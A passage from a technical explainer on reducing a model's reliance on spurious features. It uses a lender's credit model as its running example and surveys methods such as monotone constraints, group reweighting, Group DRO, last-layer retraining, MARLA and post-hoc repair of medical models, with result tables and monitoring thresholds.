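The test score on the old loans overstates how much removing a column such as the broker code hurts the model's performance, so the lender should measure the effect on later data.

Experts may approve a model because it confirms what they already believe. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of the same child-welfare model, asked screeners what made them trust its predictions. The most common answer, given ten times, was that the score agreed with their intuition. A panel of loan officers might approve columns for the same reason. Zytek and colleagues add that a restricted model can't discover unexpected patterns that might be real. They also warn that a developer could hide race inside a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", which would look reasonable to a reviewer.

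### Fixing the direction of an effect

A monotone constraint forces a model's prediction to move in only one direction as a column rises. For the debt-to-income ratio *r*, with all other columns *z* held fixed, the lender would require

$$f(r', z) \ge f(r, z) \quad \text{whenever } r' > r$$

To set the constraint, the lender needs to know the direction of the effect but not its size. The constraint prevents the model from lowering an applicant's predicted risk just because the ratio is higher.

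The constraint doesn't make the model use the ratio, because it allows predicted risk to stay the same as the ratio rises. A model that uses only the broker code satisfies it, since its predictions never change with the ratio. The constraint can even cause a model to ignore the ratio. Suppose that in the old loans 6% of low-ratio borrowers defaulted but only 3% of high-ratio borrowers did, because the high-ratio borrowers all had wealthy guarantors. If the two groups are the same size, a constrained model that uses only the ratio does best by predicting 4.5% for everyone. That is safer than predicting lower risk for high-ratio borrowers, but the ratio no longer affects the prediction.

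The lender could require a minimum slope, but it would need to know how large the effect is. Alternatively, it could fit a model to the intended variables first, then use the other columns to correct the remaining errors. The model would then rely first on the ratio for any information the ratio shares with other columns. The broker code would still gain weight, because the ratio doesn't account for the defaults among the campaign's borrowers.

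Constraining only the debt-to-income ratio is also not enough if the model uses debt and income as separate inputs. More debt raises the ratio, but the model could still lower the predicted risk through the debt column. The lender therefore has to require that predicted risk never falls as debt or the ratio rises, and never rises with income. If people with no debt really are riskier than people with a small loan, the model needs a separate yes/no column for having no debt, which the constraint doesn't cover.

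### Additive models that experts can inspect

An additive model gives each column its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\text{log-odds of default} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

An expert can check whether each curve's shape makes sense, without knowing in advance which column is spurious. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues applied a model of this type to the pneumonia records in which asthma seemed to lower the risk of death. The pattern was visible in the asthma term, which a doctor could remove or redraw.

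In the lender's model, the broker code adds 2.5 to the log-odds of the applicant with a score of 0.98. Setting that term to zero lowers the score to 0.80, below the cutoff of 0.9, and leaves the other terms unchanged. If the lender instead deleted the column and retrained, the district's curve could rise to make up for the missing term. Part of the broker code's effect may already be in that curve, so the expert should look for other columns whose curves rise without a good reason. This check is realistic with 20 columns but much harder with 400, or if the model includes terms for pairs of columns.

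### Averaging models and hiding inputs

Carter and colleagues tried two changes to training that require no knowledge of the spurious features. Ensembling averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Input dropout hides part of each input at random, in this case 20% of the pixels, during both training and testing. They measured accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on versions with corruptions such as noise or blur:

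| Network | Ordinary images | Ordinary images, with dropout | Corrupted images | Corrupted images, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.2% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 80.4% |

An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 77.0% on corrupted ones. It was more accurate than a single network in both tests, but dropout produced a larger gain on the corrupted images.

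Both methods also produced the larger sufficient input subsets mentioned earlier, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign of less overinterpretation. But a larger subset isn't necessarily more meaningful. Suppose one credit model adds 2.5 to the log-odds for broker 17, while another adds 2.5 for an advertisement that, in the old loans, only that broker's clients had seen. The average of the two models adds 1.25 for each. With a cutoff of 2.20, neither column alone is now enough for a refusal, but the two together are. The sufficient subset has grown from one column to two, and both are spurious.

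Carter and colleagues give much the same explanation for their ensembles, whose members respond to different signals and must agree before the average is confident. A less confident model also tends to need more pixels to reach the same threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, they decline to compare subset sizes between uncalibrated models. Showing people the larger subsets and asking them to name the object would be a better test.

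The gain on corrupted images is useful, but it may come from training on images with missing pixels, which resemble noisy ones. A lender that uses either method should check which columns the sufficient subsets contain, as well as how many.

### Giving rare groups more weight

If the lender knows that the broker code is spurious, it can reweight the training data so that the code no longer predicts default. It sorts the 1,000 comparable borrowers into four groups by broker and outcome: 20 of broker 17's clients who defaulted, 80 who repaid, 36 others who defaulted and 864 who repaid. It then gives every group the same total weight. With *G* groups, *n*<sub>g</sub> borrowers in group *g* and a loss ℓ for each borrower, training minimises

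$$L_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell_i$$

Each of broker 17's defaulters now counts about 43 times as much as an ordinary borrower who repaid. In the weighted data, half of each broker's clients default, so the broker code no longer predicts default. The lender must convert the scores back to real default rates before applying its cutoff.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, long served as the standard method of this kind. Instead of fixing the weights, it looks for the model *h* whose worst group has the lowest average loss *R*:

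$$\min_h \max_g R_g(h)$$

The algorithm gives more weight to groups with high losses as training proceeds. It needs a group label for every training example. It also needs strong regularisation, because a large network can memorise the few examples in a small group. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, one uncorrected network classified every training image correctly but only 1% of the new images in its worst group.

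Last-layer retraining is cheaper. It treats a network as a feature extractor *e*(*x*) followed by a final layer of weights *W*, keeps the extractor and fits new weights to held-out data:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_W L_{\text{balanced}}\big(W e(x),\, y\big)$$

This version, known as deep feature reweighting, needs group labels only for the held-out examples. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the intended variable but the final layer gives it too little weight. If a network never learned to divide debt by income, retraining the final layer can't add that ratio.

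The benefit of retraining the last layer comes mainly from examples that contradict the shortcut, which the lender still has to find. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found large improvements over ordinary training when the held-out data had a better group balance than the training data, and no improvement when the balance was the same. Some researchers had found that retraining helped even with equally unbalanced data. The experiments didn't support the paper's initial explanation for this, which was a difference in how networks represent familiar and unfamiliar examples.

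### Weighting without group labels

Automatic feature reweighting tries to find those examples through the model's own mistakes. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the original model gave to the correct answer for example *i*, the new weight is proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i}$$

where β balances the classes and γ sets how strongly the method favours badly predicted cases. Hill and colleagues find that this method, too, works mainly by balancing the groups indirectly.

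The lender's figures show how. The model gives a probability of 0.20 to the correct answer for broker 17's defaulters and 0.80 for those of its clients who repaid. For other borrowers the figures are 0.04 and 0.96. In the old data, the odds of default are six times as high for broker 17's clients as for the others. After reweighting, that ratio becomes

$$6\,e^{-\gamma(0.20 + 0.96 - 0.80 - 0.04)} = 6\,e^{-0.32\gamma}$$

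Setting γ to about 5.6 brings the ratio to 1 and removes the link. A smaller value leaves part of the link and a larger one reverses it, but the formula gives the lender no way to choose the right value. The method also can't distinguish meaningful variables from spurious ones. If the debt-to-income ratio separated 20% risks from 4% risks in the same way, the same weights would remove that link too. In the usual image benchmarks, most errors come from the shortcut because the intended feature nearly determines the answer, whereas in credit many errors are due to chance.

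Researchers usually choose settings such as γ by checking accuracy in each group, which still requires group labels. According to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, including those designed to train without it.

### How these methods fare with little data

Delzer and Bender tested the methods under conditions closer to those of a hospital with few records. They used 800 training images, with only eight from each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two from each rare group, except in one dataset that was naturally small. They also tried a method that finds the direction in a network's internal signals that corresponds to the spurious feature and penalises the network for reacting to it. The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies for four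 of their nine settings. The spurious features were a watermark on photographs of faces, the colour tint of tissue slides from two hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles.

| Setting | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Penalty on the spurious direction | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, watermark linked to both classes | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
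| Tissue slides, tint linked to both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue slides, tint linked to one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Generated counterexamples did best in six of the nine settings. But on the tissue slides with the weaker link, they brought no improvement on average, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The comparison also favours this method because its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods never saw. Last-layer retraining had only 32 images in most settings. On the follicles, it had 372 and came within about a percentage point of the best result.

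The group labels in the table were correct. When Delzer and Bender inferred them by clustering explanations of the model's decisions, they got usable labels in only five of the nine settings. With inferred labels, last-layer retraining on the follicles fell from 82.7% to 76.1%, and the penalty method fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network. Two validation images per rare group are also far too few to choose settings reliably.

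Each additional spurious feature makes the problem worse by splitting the data into smaller groups, as *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out. With ten suspicious yes/no columns and two outcomes, a lender would have 2,048 groups, many of them empty. The cases within a rare group may also differ between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that leading methods fail when this happens.

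### Rank-constrained adaptation

Training a model to protect known groups can harm a group that nobody has labelled. Suppose model A has error rates of 10% and 12% in two known groups of borrowers and 10% in an unlabelled group, while model B's error rates are 11%, 11% and 20%. Group DRO selects model B because its highest error rate in a known group is 11%, compared with 12% for model A. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that, for at least one choice of omitted group, Group DRO either has no advantage over ordinary training or can leave that group worse off.

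Their own method, MARLA, starts from an ordinarily trained network and works as follows:

1. On held-out data, give each example a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$, so that badly predicted examples count more. Apart from the class factor, these are the same relative weights as in automatic feature reweighting.
2. Find the few directions in the network's internal signals along which the weighted examples vary most. Call the matrix of these *k* directions *V*.
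3. Learn a correction to the model's raw output *f*(*x*) that can use only those directions:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^{\top}V^{\top}e(x)$$

Training changes only the small matrix *A*. It starts at zero, so the corrected model is at first identical to the original. Limiting the directions reduces how much training can disturb what the network already does well. On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group was 90.1% with this limit and 82.0% when the researchers retrained the whole final layer.

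They compared MARLA with many other methods on seven datasets. Without any group labels, it had the best worst-group accuracy on five. Two of the datasets were clinical tables:

| Method, without group labels | Heart patients, worst group | Intensive care, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 72.1% |
| Just Train Twice, which repeats earlier mistakes more often | 67.2% | 72.1% |
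| Automatic feature reweighting | 52.7% | 74.2% |
| MARLA | 94.2% | 78.2% |

MARLA's gain for heart patients is smaller than the variation between its three runs, but its gain in intensive care is substantial. On the heart data, two older methods meant to protect weak groups did far worse than no correction at all, which matters as much for a business as MARLA's gains. When the researchers knew only one attribute, such as age or sex, MARLA was best in six of nine settings. With complete group labels, other methods sometimes beat it, for example by 89.4% to 85.0% on hair colour in photographs.

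The groups in the clinical tables were defined by age, sex and race, so better results for the worst group show that the model serves patients more evenly, but not that it now relies on the intended variables. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels can mislead MARLA, a weakness it shares with any method that learns from mistakes. MARLA also can't add a feature that the network never learned or correct a failure that is absent from the held-out data.

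### Repairing a medical model after training

Developers can also change a model that has already been trained. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) extended Reveal2Revise, a procedure that finds a spurious feature, identifies how the network represents it, suppresses it and tests the model again. They applied it to models for skin lesions, the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

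The search looks for images that a network handles unusually, or for internal signals that behave unlike the rest. In the skin model, it found rulers, plasters and hair. Unusual reasoning can be medically valid, so an expert has to judge each finding. The software then uses a few examples with and without a ruler to estimate a direction *v* in the network's internal signals *a*(*x*) that represents "ruler". Sorting all images by their score $v^{\top}a(x)$ lets the expert check the most likely cases first. The method found rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

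One repair replaces the amount of "ruler" in every image with the average amount in images without one. If *z* is the average signal for those images and *v* has length 1, the new signal is

$$a_{\text{new}}(x) = a(x) - v\,v^{\top}\big(a(x) - z\big)$$

Like SpuFix, this needs no retraining, but it acts on the signals within the network instead of the score for a class. If a useful feature shares part of the removed direction, the method can also remove some of that feature, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. For example, if broker 17's campaign clients also paid late more often, removing "broker 17" from a credit network might remove some information about late payments.

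A more cautious version changes only images that seem to contain the artefact. Pahde and colleagues tested it on three artefacts that they had added to one class of training images. They compared accuracy on clean test images with accuracy after adding the artefact to test images from every class:

| Artefact | Clean images | Images with the artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Dark microscope circle, skin lesions | 87% | 60% |
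| Timestamp, digestive tract | 97% | 92% |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 81% | 76% |

All the repairs they tried improved accuracy on images with the artefact. But the skin model still lost 27 points when the circle appeared, so suppressing the known direction had removed only part of the circle's influence. Delzer and Bender also warn that if developers later retrain the layers that come before the repair, the network may represent the spurious feature in a new direction, which would undo the correction. After any repair or retraining, a lender should repeat the tests of whole column groups that it used on the original model.

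### Monitoring the model in use

Reliance tests on a fixed set of applications give the same result every month until someone changes the model. The lender's model relied on the broker code equally before and after the campaign ended, but the code's link to default changed. Monitoring therefore has to cover the applicants and the outcomes as well as the model.

The most direct measure of a model's reliance on a suspect column is the share of decisions that change when the lender replaces the column's value with a neutral one. The lender can calculate this at once because it requires no repayment records. Suppose the lender receives 5,000 applications a month and the share is normally 2%, or 100 decisions. If the decisions are independent, chance produces a standard deviation of about 10, so a month with more than 130 changed decisions is over three standard deviations above normal and should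 be reviewed. The lender also needs an absolute limit on the share, because an alarm based on changes in the share would never detect a model that relied heavily on the broker code from the start.

The lender can likewise measure how much the model relies on the intended variables by shuffling debt, income and ratio together and averaging the change in score. It should repeat this on the same applications after every retraining. To see how much the result varies by chance, it can train several models on the same data with different random seeds. If a new model's result falls below that range, the model relies less on debt burden than its predecessors did, even if its test score has improved.

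To check outcomes, the lender can use the sample of 50 loans to broker 17's clients described earlier. Four or fewer of these loans would default only about 2% of the time if the old default rate of 20% still held, but about 95% of the time if the rate had fallen to 4%. The lender could therefore reasonably remove the code's influence if four or fewer default.

| What to track | When | What should trigger a review |
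|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change when the broker code becomes neutral | Monthly and after retraining | More than 2.6% of decisions, or a fixed limit |
| Change in score when debt, income and ratio are shuffled together | After retraining | A value below the range for repeated training runs |
| Share of applications from each broker, and of missing values in each column | Weekly | A jump larger than ordinary weekly variation |
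| Defaults among 50 sample loans from broker 17 | When the loans have had time to default | Four or fewer |

These limits are starting points based on the example's figures, and a lender with fewer applications would need wider ones. A jump in applications from one broker may have an innocent cause, or it may occur because applicants have learned what the model rewards, as participants in the Kenya experiment did when they saw the formula.

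Because defaults take months to appear, some events should trigger a review before any of the model's metrics change. These include the start or end of a sales campaign, a new application form and a change in how staff fill in a column. The marketing department knew the date broker 17's payment holidays would stop. If it had told the people who maintain the model, they could have neutralised the broker code that day.
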